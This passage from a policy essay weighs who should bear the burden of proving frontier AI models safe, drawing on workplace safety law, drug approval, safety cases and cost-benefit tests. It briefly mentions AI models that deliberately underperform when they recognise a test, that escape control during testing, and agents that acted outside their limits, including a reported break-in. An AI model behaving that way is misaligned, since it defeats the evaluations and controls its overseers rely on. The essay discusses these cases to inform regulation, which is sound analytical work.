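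The appeal judges sent the charge back for trial. The prosecution only had to prove that the company exposed people to a risk that was more than "trivial or fanciful". It did not have to prove that anyone could have foreseen the danger, or that the company had caused the death. A child could reach the button from outside, and that was enough to require the company to answer the charge. Foreseeability could still matter, but the company would have to raise it as part of its defence.

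The prosecution's task is harder when nobody has been hurt. Lord Hope said it must then identify the particular risk and prove how the employer broke its duty. But courts can convict before anyone is injured. In a 1993 case about the Science Museum in London, the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction over badly maintained cooling towers that could have spread legionnaires' disease. The prosecution did not have to show that any bacteria had reached people in the street.

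HSE is cautious about relying on section 40 even where it applies. It advises its prosecutors to present evidence of what the employer could have done, because they may not be able to do so after closing their case. An approved code of practice, a kind of official guidance, can help them. If the employer did not follow a relevant provision of the code, the court treats that as proof of a breach unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way.

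For frontier AI, the British model would put most of the burden of proof about precautions on the developer, but only after a prosecutor had proved beyond reasonable doubt that the developer had exposed people to a real risk. That would be easy after a disaster, but before one the prosecutor would have to identify a danger that experts dispute. Section 40 also doesn't delay the activity. An employer can switch on a machine without first proving its case to anyone, and a lack of evidence counts against it only if it is prosecuted.

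### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission thought even this rule was too lenient on employers. A 1989 European directive required employers to keep their workers safe and healthy in every aspect of their work, whereas the British Act limited the duty to what was reasonably practicable. The Commission first complained in 1997 and took Britain to court in 2005.

The Commission argued that an employer should answer for any harm to its workers, according to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007). The directive let governments relax this only for events beyond an employer's control, or exceptional events that no amount of care could have prevented. British law also excused employers who could show that a precaution would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Commission objected to considering cost at all, since under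 the directive's preamble safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". It added that Britain and Ireland had asked for the "reasonably practicable" wording during the negotiations, without success.

Britain replied that its employers were automatically guilty of a crime unless they could prove a narrow defence, and that the courts ignored an employer's finances when judging that defence. It also said it had long had one of the lowest numbers of workplace accidents in Europe.

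The Court dismissed the Commission's case. It held that the directive created a general duty of safety but did not require governments to hold employers liable for accidents that were nobody's fault. The Commission had also weakened its position by accepting that the duty did not require zero risk, and that an employer might properly take no precautions against a very small risk. It never explained clearly what the duty did require, so the Court could not tell how the British wording fell short.

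The Court decided the case on the burden of proof. In this kind of case the Commission has to prove the infringement and "may not rely on any presumption". The Court found that the Commission had not done so, but it did not rule that the British wording satisfied the directive. The British rule stayed in force throughout the ten-year dispute.

### When the regulator must prove the danger

American workplace law put the burden of proof on the regulator in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence that benzene caused cancer at much higher concentrations, but little evidence about its effects at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen was safe, and to set the limit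 as low as industry could manage.

The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice Stevens, in the lead opinion, read the statute as requiring OSHA to find, before setting any standard, that workplaces posed a "significant risk" which the standard could reduce. OSHA had to show that this was more likely than not. It had instead left industry to prove that a safe level existed, which Stevens thought the statute did not allow.

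He did not demand precision. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well call a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. OSHA could decide where to draw the line between them and could use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

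Justice Marshall, in dissent, objected that the decision would prevent OSHA from acting when science could not yet measure the danger. He was partly right. OSHA carried out a numerical risk assessment and reissued the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after first issuing it. Until then, the legal limit stayed at ten times that level.

### Approval before sale

For medicines, by contrast, the company has to prove safety. In 1937 an American company sold a syrup made by dissolving a drug in a poisonous solvent, and it killed more than 100 people. No law had required the company to test the syrup. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug.

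Under the 1938 law, a company could still start selling a drug without the FDA's explicit approval if the agency did not object within a fixed period, initially 60 days. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries, nearly reached the American market this way. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed it, kept the period from running out by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete. She had no proof that the drug was dangerous when she began.

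Congress changed the default in 1962. A company now has to wait for the FDA's approval however long it takes, and must provide evidence that the drug is safe and "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. The FDA must refuse an application if it has too little information to decide whether the drug is safe, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

The FDA's standard of proof is demanding, but companies can meet it. In practice, "safe" means that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will take it, so the FDA can approve cancer treatments with severe side effects. Companies also have an established way to produce the evidence, by giving the drug to gradually larger groups of people under controlled conditions.

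### The precautionary principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992. Governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This is narrower than "better safe than sorry", which is how the principle is often summed up.

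Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, opponents of a cost-effective measure to prevent environmental damage cannot block it just because the science is unsettled. But the declaration does not require polluters to prove that their activities are safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

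The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves. Banning a technology can also cause serious harm, for example by keeping a drug from people who need it. If every possible harm justifies precaution, the principle forbids both the technology and the ban.

A workable version of the precautionary principle therefore needs some initial grounds for concern before the burden of proof shifts. HSE's 2001 guidance sets two conditions for applying the principle. There must be good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, based on evidence or at least a plausible account of how the harm would come about, so merely imagining a disaster is not enough. The uncertainty must also be too great for a normal risk assessment.

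### Affirmative safety for frontier AI

The proposal to make frontier developers show that their models are safe borrows mainly from the regulation of medicines and nuclear power. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) call this approach affirmative safety in *Affirmative Safety: An Approach to Risk Management for High-Risk AI*. A company that wants to develop or deploy a high-risk system would have to present evidence that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator.

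To show that the risk is low enough, developers could test how a model behaves, study its internal workings, and document how they trained it. They would also have to show that the company can manage the risk, for example by protecting the model from theft and responding to an emergency.

The proposal covers development as well as release because some of the harm could happen before any release. A thief could steal a model that its developer had decided never to release, and a model could escape its developer's control during testing.

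Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) also argue, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, that developers should have to demonstrate that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. They say regulators should not treat future models as "safe unless proven unsafe", because current tests can easily miss problems and governments may not acquire the expertise to test models themselves.

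The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, has the strictest default. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement leaves the standard of proof largely undefined, because it does not specify how broad the consensus must be or who would decide that it existed.

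### Knowledge, control and irreversibility

The argument that succeeded in *Davies* was based on who knows more. A developer has the model's weights, its training records and all internal test results, while an outside tester may get a few weeks with the finished product. If the tester has to prove the danger, the developer benefits from any danger the tester did not have time to find.

But *Davies* concerned facts that the defendant knew, such as what he had shouted and which way the digger was facing. A frontier developer may not know whether its model has a dangerous ability, because nobody has a reliable way of finding out. The argument for putting the burden on the developer then has to rest on control. The developer chose to create the uncertainty and can pay for better tests, limit who uses the model, or wait, while members of the public can do none of these things. Lord Hope's comparison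 with the trader applies here, since a company that sells a product for profit can be expected to find out what it is selling.

The argument for making developers prove their case before they proceed is that some harms can't be undone. Section 40 applies after the event, which is tolerable when accidents are small enough for the law to punish the employer and for other employers to learn from the case. Punishment and lessons would be of little use after an engineered pandemic. A developer also can't recall a model once people have downloaded the weights. A regulator that wrongly delays a safe model, however, can usually correct the mistake by approving the model later.

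### Objections and replies

British employers already have to prove that no further precaution was reasonably practicable. They can do this because the standard is the balance of probabilities and because the argument in court concerns a few specific precautions, not every imaginable one. Drug companies can also prove that their products are safe, since "safe" does not mean harmless. Both examples count against the critics' objection that a developer that had to prove its model safe could never release anything because nobody can prove a negative.

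The objection is stronger against a demand for near-certainty about rare events. If a model's true rate of dangerous behaviour is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, a developer has to get this chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/*p* tests with no dangerous behaviour. A limit of one in a million would need about three million such tests, all realistic. A model that could distinguish tests from real use would invalidate the calculation.

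A developer in this position can still change what it has to prove. For example, it may be unable to show that a model would never help a terrorist, but able to show that only vetted laboratories can use the relevant abilities. It would usually present this as a safety case, a structured argument that draws on more than test results. If it still can't make a convincing argument, the objection amounts to a complaint that the rule would stop a model nobody can show to be safe, which is the rule's purpose.

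Another worry is that the burden of proof would protect the largest companies. Compiling the evidence costs about the same whether a company has a hundred customers or a hundred million, and established firms can afford more lawyers and testers. The usual reply is to apply the rule only to the most capable models, whose developers already spend heavily on training. This would reduce the established firms' advantage but not remove it. New developers could also be allowed to reuse tests and safeguards that a regulator had already accepted. American makers of generic drugs have had a similar option since 1984: they can rely on the original manufacturer's evidence if they show that their product is equivalent. However, two AI models are rarely as similar as a generic drug and the original.

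The objection that delay does harm is harder to answer. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law, though other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. Patients die while waiting for treatments that turn out to work, and they are harder to identify than the victims of a bad drug. A regulator that expects blame only for what it approves will tend to be too slow. If frontier models speed up medical research, delaying them would harm patients in the same way.

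Supporters of affirmative safety can reply that the rule need not cover everything a model does. A regulator could let a developer release a model to a limited group while it gathered more evidence, much as the FDA lets some seriously ill patients use unapproved drugs. Legislators could also set deadlines for decisions, but they would have to choose carefully what happens when a deadline passes, because the deadline in the 1938 drug law made missing evidence count in favour of the drug.

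The case for requiring developers to prove that a model is safe is much stronger for models that could plausibly contribute to mass deaths, because that harm would be permanent, while a delay would only postpone most of the benefits. Briefly delaying a customer service chatbot might do more harm than it prevents, so the arguments above don't show that developers should have to prove every model safe.

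### One test result, two outcomes

A made-up trial shows how much these rules matter. A developer asks 200 people with no scientific training to complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen. Half of them can use the new model and half have only the internet. Eighteen of the 100 people with the model succeed, compared with 12 of the 100 without it. Suppose everyone agrees that the model would be too dangerous to release if it raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points.

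The observed increase is 6 points, but the groups are small. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation, runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 16, so the model may make no difference or may be well over the limit.

The regulator cannot prove with 95% confidence that the increase exceeds 10 points, and the developer cannot prove with the same confidence that it is no more than 10 points. The developer can therefore release the model if the burden of proof is on the regulator, but not if it is on the developer.

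The standard of proof matters as much as the allocation. If chance variation is the only source of doubt, and nobody had a firm view before the trial, the probability that the increase exceeds 10 points is about one in five. On the balance of probabilities, the developer would therefore win whichever side had the burden:

| Who must persuade | More likely than not | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
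| The regulator, that the increase is above 10 points | Release | Release |
| The developer, that it is 10 points or less | Release | No release |

So a law that moved the burden of proof to developers but kept the ordinary civil standard would still allow this release, despite a one in five chance that the model was too dangerous. Preventing the release would require a higher standard of proof.

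If the testers then found that the model might have recognised the exercise and deliberately answered badly, the one in five figure would be worthless. Neither side could show that its view was more likely than not, so the side with the burden of proof would lose under either standard.

A trial with 1,000 people in each group could settle the original doubt. If the success rates stayed the same, the interval would run from about 3 to 9 points, and the developer could meet the 95% standard. A developer that has to persuade the regulator would have a strong reason to pay for that trial. If the regulator has the burden of proof, the developer can already release the model, and the larger trial could only affect the release by blocking it.

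## How a developer argues that its risk is low enough

A good test result rarely proves that a model is safe to release. A developer with the burden of proof also has to explain why the test covers the ways people could misuse the model, how much its safeguards help, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies in many hazardous industries set out this kind of explanation in a safety case, which is an argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

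Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and regulations from 1992 require them for offshore oil and gas installations. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt the older approach of following design rules, because the rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of the whole system.

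### The four components

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components:

- Objectives are the conditions that the system must meet to be safe enough.
- Arguments are the claims that, if true, together show that the system meets the objectives.
- Evidence is the material that supports the claims, such as test results and experts' reports.
- Scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the system and with which safeguards.

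The developer writes the safety case, and someone else reviews it, assuming that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. A board or a regulator then decides whether to go ahead. A regulator may both review the case and make the decision.

Under this definition, a developer making a safety case has to explain why passing the tests in its safety framework means the risk is acceptable, not just report that it ran them all. If the framework allows the release of any model below a certain capability threshold, the developer has to justify that threshold.

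The scope of a safety case matters because a model can become more dangerous after release, as people find better ways to prompt it and connect it to other software. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of such improvements and some further training. When this allowance runs out, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

A developer's argument can state its objective as a number or a phrase. One sketch of such an argument uses a number, treating the risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Under the reasonably practicable standard, the developer would also need to list the measures it had rejected and give its reasons. The sketch does not include such a list.

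### A short argument about biological weapons

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can help a novice with several laboratory steps towards a dangerous pathogen. The company can't argue that the model is too weak to matter, which is the simplest kind of safety case, so it has to rely on its safeguards. Its top claim is that offering the model through its own monitored service does not create an unacceptable risk of someone using it to make a biological weapon. An invented version of the argument might run as follows:

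| Claim | Evidence | Judgement in words |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows the main ways the model could help an attacker | A report by biologists and security specialists | The list is *adequately* complete |
| A filter blocks dangerous requests | The filter stopped 99% of test requests | It is *sufficiently* reliable against a determined attacker |
| The company removes people who keep trying | In a drill, staff closed each account after three blocked requests | They act quickly *enough* |
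| Outsiders cannot steal the model's weights | A security firm tried for a month and failed | The weights are *adequately* protected |
| The residual risk is acceptable | Experts' estimates of the harm that could still occur, and a costed list of rejected measures | The risk is low *enough*, and further measures would be *grossly* disproportionate |

The evidence in each row is about something the company can observe, but the claim goes further, and the word in italics covers the gap. The filter is a good example. If each dangerous request has a 1% chance of getting through, and the chances are independent, someone who makes 100 requests will get at least one answer with a probability of:

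1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A filter that stops 99% of requests therefore does little on its own to stop a patient attacker. Closing an account after three blocked requests cuts the attacker's chance of success to about 3% per account. But an attacker who can open 30 accounts has a chance of about 60%, almost as high as before. So the word "sufficiently" is justified only if the company also makes it hard to open new accounts, which the table does not mention. The real chance is probably higher, since attackers learn from their failures.

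A single answer may also be of little use to someone who needs 50 answers and a laboratory. The company could argue this, but it would have to do so explicitly and provide evidence.

The last row of the table depends most on judgement, because no test measures how much risk of a biological attack is acceptable. A reviewer who disagrees with the company's conclusion can at least see which judgement to challenge.

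### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. They complain, among other things, that some published examples give evidence in place of an argument. They cite a cyberattack safety case template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in which evidence directly supports a claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack. The company would make the same mistake if it placed the filter's test score directly under the claim "sufficiently reliable" and left out the reasoning about repeated attempts and new accounts.

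Feakins and colleagues' larger complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. Developers test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they have not found it doing anything dangerous. Aircraft makers test their products too, but the main reason to trust an aircraft is that engineers reduced the danger at each stage of design. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to start before development and continue until the system is retired. For a frontier model, it would cover decisions such as the choice of training data and architecture.

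This criticism matters especially for a standard based on what is reasonably practicable, because the cost of a measure depends on when the developer considers it. Removing material about pathogens from the training data may be fairly cheap before training. After training, it could mean repeating much of the work at enormous cost. A developer that first looks for safeguards just before release could then truthfully say that the better option would cost grossly more than it was worth. A reviewer who saw only the deployment argument might accept this, even though the developer had made the measure expensive by waiting.

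The AI researchers gave development some attention. Buhl and colleagues note that companies in some industries write the safety case before they build the system and keep updating it, though they chose deployment as their main example. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that others also mention development, but find the discussion too brief to be of much use.

Their own example also leaves out how the person responsible for the risk decides that the remaining weapons risk is low enough, although it records what the developer did and in what order. The example starts with the information about dangerous weapons in a model's training data, which they say a developer cannot remove completely because there is so much data. The developer first trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, then trains it to reason about safety rules before it answers. At the end, the person responsible for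 the risk may accept that the first kind of training has made the model more inclined to flatter its users.

### Judging confidence without a probability

A reviewer has to judge how likely the argument is to be right as well as how large a risk it describes. These are separate quantities, and the doubt can matter more than the stated risk. Suppose a safety case puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then:

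0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

This is about 50 times the figure in the safety case, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

Confidence in the conclusion is hard to calculate from confidence in each claim, because the result depends on how the doubts are related, which is hard to know. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five claims in the table, the chance that all five are true is about 77% if the doubts are independent, but it could be anywhere from 75% to 95% depending on how they overlap. Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed the proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in such arguments and found that the techniques could give implausible results.

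In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a safety case, in this instance an argument that a model could not give cyber attackers significant help. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that safety engineers developed for examining such arguments. They found it difficult to produce reliable numbers, but the attempt helped them improve the safety case.

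Much of the method works without numbers. The reviewer first checks whether the conclusion would have to be true if all the supporting claims were. Then the reviewer looks for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the filter, a reviewer might object that all the test requests were in English, or that an attacker could split a dangerous question into several harmless-looking ones. The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, add a safeguard, or narrow the claim. If it can do none of these, it records the defeater as a residual doubt, and whoever makes the decision has to accept that doubt or refuse to go ahead.

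Confidence in a safety case depends on how hard people have looked for defeaters, or reasons to doubt its argument, and how serious the unanswered ones are. A regulator could reject a safety case because the company had no answer to the objection that attackers might split a dangerous question into harmless-looking ones, without having to estimate how often they would succeed. The method still requires judgement, but a disagreement about a particular defeater is much easier to settle than one about whether a model is "safe".

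Nobody can investigate every possible defeater, so Barrett and colleagues propose a way to decide which to examine first. They also had several AI models estimate how confident to be in individual claims, compare their reasons and revise their answers, a procedure that normally uses human experts. Using models makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

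### Paper safety and the loss of the Nimrod

A company can produce a long, well-organised safety case without learning anything about its risks. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died.

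Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably leaked onto a hot-air pipe. The design flaw that made this possible had existed for decades. BAE Systems had written a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

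Requiring a duty holder to prove that its risk is low enough does little good if the reviewer accepts whatever it submits. Neither the Ministry of Defence's team nor the independent adviser properly checked the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The people who prepared the safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job.

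Frontier developers could easily make a similar mistake. A company that has released several models without a disaster may come to regard the next safety case as a formality, even if the next model is much more capable. Its record would then be weaker evidence of safety than the Nimrod's, because the Nimrod remained much the same aircraft for 30 years.

### Safety cases or risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) that the safety case format encourages bad reasoning. He expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce poor ones and to make employees less likely to look for evidence of danger. He also doubts that a company's failure to demonstrate safety would be compelling enough to trigger strong action. He wants developers to publish risk reports instead, compiling the evidence on their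 current and near-future level of catastrophic risk.

A developer's employee whose job is to show that a model is safe plausibly has little reason to run a test that might show the opposite. Haddon-Cave had a similar concern, and recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on the risk. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea of risk cases.

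Defenders of safety cases reply that Greenblatt is describing a badly made one. A proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so the people writing it should find problems early instead of defending a finished product. This fairly describes good practice, but it doesn't show that companies under commercial pressure will follow it. An established aircraft maker produced the Nimrod's flawed safety case, in an industry that already knew the method. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

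Risk reports also have a weakness, because they can describe the evidence honestly without settling whether the developer may proceed. If the evidence is inconclusive, a safety case fails, but a risk report can simply record the uncertainty. Greenblatt partly accepts this criticism, since he wants developers to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. He also suggests that a developer could include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise.

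That combination seems better than either document alone. His doubt about strong action applies mainly to voluntary publication, where a company that fails to make its case can go ahead anyway. It would apply much less if the company needed a regulator's approval.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI published guidelines on 28 September 2026, after several incidents in which its AI agents acted outside their limits, including a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The guidelines cover only this stage, not deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). They therefore address part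 of what the York researchers found missing.

The safety case would cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, isolates it from outside systems, and monitors what it does. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert within a set time, the training run would pause automatically.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process for a training run's safety case. Someone from another team would look for flaws in the case, assess the risk independently and set out the findings in a dissent, to which the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and each could veto the run. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, would have access to the documents,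 and auditors would have enough access to check the claims.

The written dissent is a sensible response to Greenblatt's worry because it gives someone the job of finding evidence of danger. The individual vetoes also help, since the head of safety could stop a run without persuading the other leaders. But all the reviewers with vetoes would be OpenAI executives, and the account mentions no veto for the auditors.

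The standard of sufficiency is much less definite than the procedure. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It reports no level of risk above which the leaders must use their vetoes, and no equivalent of gross disproportion for deciding which further safeguards the company must add. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that at each stage OpenAI evaluates whether its combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". The word "sufficient" has the same role here as in the invented argument about biological weapons.

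In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but he does not believe that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is also uneasy about relying on a list of risks, and such a list does omit any risk its writers did not foresee.

OpenAI had paused training its most capable models after one of them briefly gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

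Under the guidelines, a new vulnerability that could invalidate a safety case should immediately trigger a plan to pause every affected training run. Applying this rule requires judging whether the vulnerability invalidates the safety case or only weakens it. A developer has an incentive to decide that it only weakens the case when a pause would be expensive.

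## Applying the test to catastrophic harm from AI

Under the reasonably practicable standard, a developer that would rather not pause a training run, or add another safeguard before a release, can argue that the cost is out of proportion to the risk. A regulator can check that argument using HSE's arithmetic for the chemical plant. For an AI model, the same arithmetic breaks down at the step that requires a probability of catastrophic harm.

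### A release decision

In an invented example, a company plans to sell access to a new model for one year and then replace it. Someone could use the model to cause an event that kills 10,000 people, and a safeguard costing £10 million would eliminate that risk. The regulator values each death prevented at £2 million. Because so many people could die, it applies a disproportion factor of 10, the most that HSE would normally expect.

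The event would do 10,000 × £2 million = £20 billion worth of harm. If P is the probability of the event in a year, the most the company might have to spend for that year is:

10 × P × £20 billion

The model is in service for only one year, so the whole £10 million counts against one year's benefit.

| Yearly probability | Expected deaths | Spending limit for the year | Must the company add the £10 million safeguard? |
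|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | £200,000 | No |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | £10 million | Borderline |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | £200 million | Yes |

Suppose the company's experts put the probability at one in a million and outside experts put it at one in a thousand. The safeguard then costs 50 times the limit on the company's estimate, but only a twentieth of the limit on the outside experts' estimate. No other input matters nearly as much. Doubling the value of a life only doubles the limit, while the dispute over the probability changes it by a factor of 1,000. Although the standard sets no numerical target, the people applying it still need a probability estimate, and their answer depends on whose estimate they believe.

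The limit also depends on the period considered. If the company published the model's weights, it could not withdraw the model after a year. Over 25 years, the life of HSE's chemical plant, the limit at one in a million would rise from £200,000 to £5 million. It would be about £4.1 million if the regulator discounted future benefits at 1.5% a year, the highest rate that HSE allowed in its 2003 figures.

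A regulator can give weight to both experts. A 5% chance that the outsiders are right raises the probability to about 1 in 20,000, by the same calculation as for a safety case that may be wrong, and that is just enough to require the safeguard.

HSE's allowance for uncertain inputs supports the same conclusion. The estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 and the safeguard costs only 50 times the company's limit, so the company hasn't made its case.

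The company would then argue, perhaps rightly, that one in a thousand is not a credible estimate. If every estimate counted, the most alarmed expert would decide every case, so the regulator still has to judge which estimates deserve any weight.

### When the harm has no limit

Some researchers fear harm far worse than 10,000 deaths. Feakins and colleagues point out that if deploying a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. They think the reasonably practicable standard eases this problem, because whoever is responsible for the risk may deploy the system once the burden of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

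The formula doesn't work if the loss from a catastrophe is treated as infinite. A company may refuse a measure only if its cost exceeds k × P × L, where k is the disproportion factor, P is the amount by which the measure reduces the probability of the catastrophe, and L is the loss. If L is infinite, no finite cost can exceed this product, so the company would have to adopt every measure that made the catastrophe even slightly less likely. It also couldn't rank the measures, because halving the risk and nearly eliminating it would both have infinite benefits. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis has the same problem.

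The best reply is that the loss is enormous but finite. Eight billion deaths at £2 million each come to £16,000 trillion. The spending limit would be £160 billion a year at a yearly probability of one in a million, and £160 million a year at one in a billion. So the test does give a limit, although it may be more than the company has, and HSE doesn't accept inability to pay as an excuse.

These figures are hard to trust. They leave out everyone who would otherwise have been born later. HSE also drew its values partly from research on road accidents, and values suited to decisions about road safety may make no sense when applied to the death of everyone.

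Feakins and colleagues do have a point if the people applying the standard avoid multiplication, as judges usually do. Asquith asked whether the risk was insignificant beside the sacrifice, and a judge could say yes about a sufficiently remote danger without putting a price on extinction. HSE also doesn't expect duty holders to consider hazards that are not a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm. But in both cases, human judgement about which dangers to take seriously eases the problem, and comparing cost with risk contributes little. A company could use the same freedom to dismiss extinction as science fiction, so somebody outside it has to check that judgement.

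### Whether waiting counts as a safeguard

The release example took it as given that the company would release its model and covered only what it should add. Shavell (1980) explains the problem with that assumption in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. A taxi driver who takes due care isn't liable for hitting a pedestrian, so taxi fares don't include the cost of the accidents that careful drivers still have. Fares are therefore too low, people take too many taxis, and more pedestrians get hurt.

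Courts could ask whether a journey was worth making. They seldom do, because they would need to know how many miles each person ought to drive, and Shavell doubts they are competent to decide this. He expects exceptions where the right amount of an activity is obvious. For example, the law has sometimes refused to help people who moved next to a nuisance and then complained about it.

Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, expects courts to be just as narrow about AI. He expects them to ask whether a company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it.

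The same problem affects anything else the standard of care omits. Shavell gives the example of research into safer technology. If courts don't consider how much of it a company does, the company will probably do too little. Similarly, a frontier developer could adopt every known safeguard but spend almost nothing on inventing better ones. Shavell also reports the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky's point that controlling each firm's activity isn't enough if too many firms enter the industry. If ten developers each create a risk that a regulator would accept from one company, their combined risk is roughly ten times as large.

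Whether delay counts as a precaution is partly a matter of definition. Dari Mattiacci argues in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level* that any precaution can be described either as taking more care or as doing less of something. It counts as "care" if the negligence standard includes it. Legislators could therefore settle the question by listing delay among the measures a developer must consider.

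A temporary delay fits British practice quite well, because HSE counts a shutdown among the costs of a safety measure. Suppose two more months of testing would halve the risk in the release example and cost the company £60 million in profit. If the yearly probability is one in a thousand, halving it justifies spending up to £100 million, so the company has to wait. If the probability is one in a million, the limit is only £100,000, so the company doesn't have to wait.

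The company could fairly argue that most of the lost sales should count. Unlike oil left in the ground, a model loses value while its release is delayed, because competitors soon overtake it. A developer that waits two months may therefore lose two months of sales for good. But if every developer had to wait, the model would go out of date more slowly and the delay would cost each of them less. A general rule can therefore make a delay reasonably practicable even if the same delay would be ruinous for one company acting alone.

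The test is harder to apply to the option of not training a model at all, because HSE can't reject the only design that would achieve a business's essential purpose. A company whose stated purpose is to sell useful software could do so with a less capable model, but it would have no alternative if its stated purpose were to build the most capable model in the world. A regulator should prefer the broader description, because otherwise a company could justify any hazard by including it in its stated purpose.

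One remedy is strict liability, which makes the developer pay for the harm however careful it was. Under this rule, Shavell's taxi drivers would have to raise their fares to cover the accidents, and people would take fewer taxis. Shavell (2019) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that the rule is generally better than negligence at controlling dangerous activities, and that courts are wrong to exempt common ones. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has proposed strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI systems.

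Strict liability would make a developer consider whether to build a model as well as how carefully to build it. But it deters harm only to the extent that the developer expects to pay for it. A company worth £5 billion can't pay for £20 billion of harm, so it has too little reason to prevent harm beyond £5 billion, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Liability therefore can't replace a power to stop the activity before it causes harm.

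### As low as practicable and still too high

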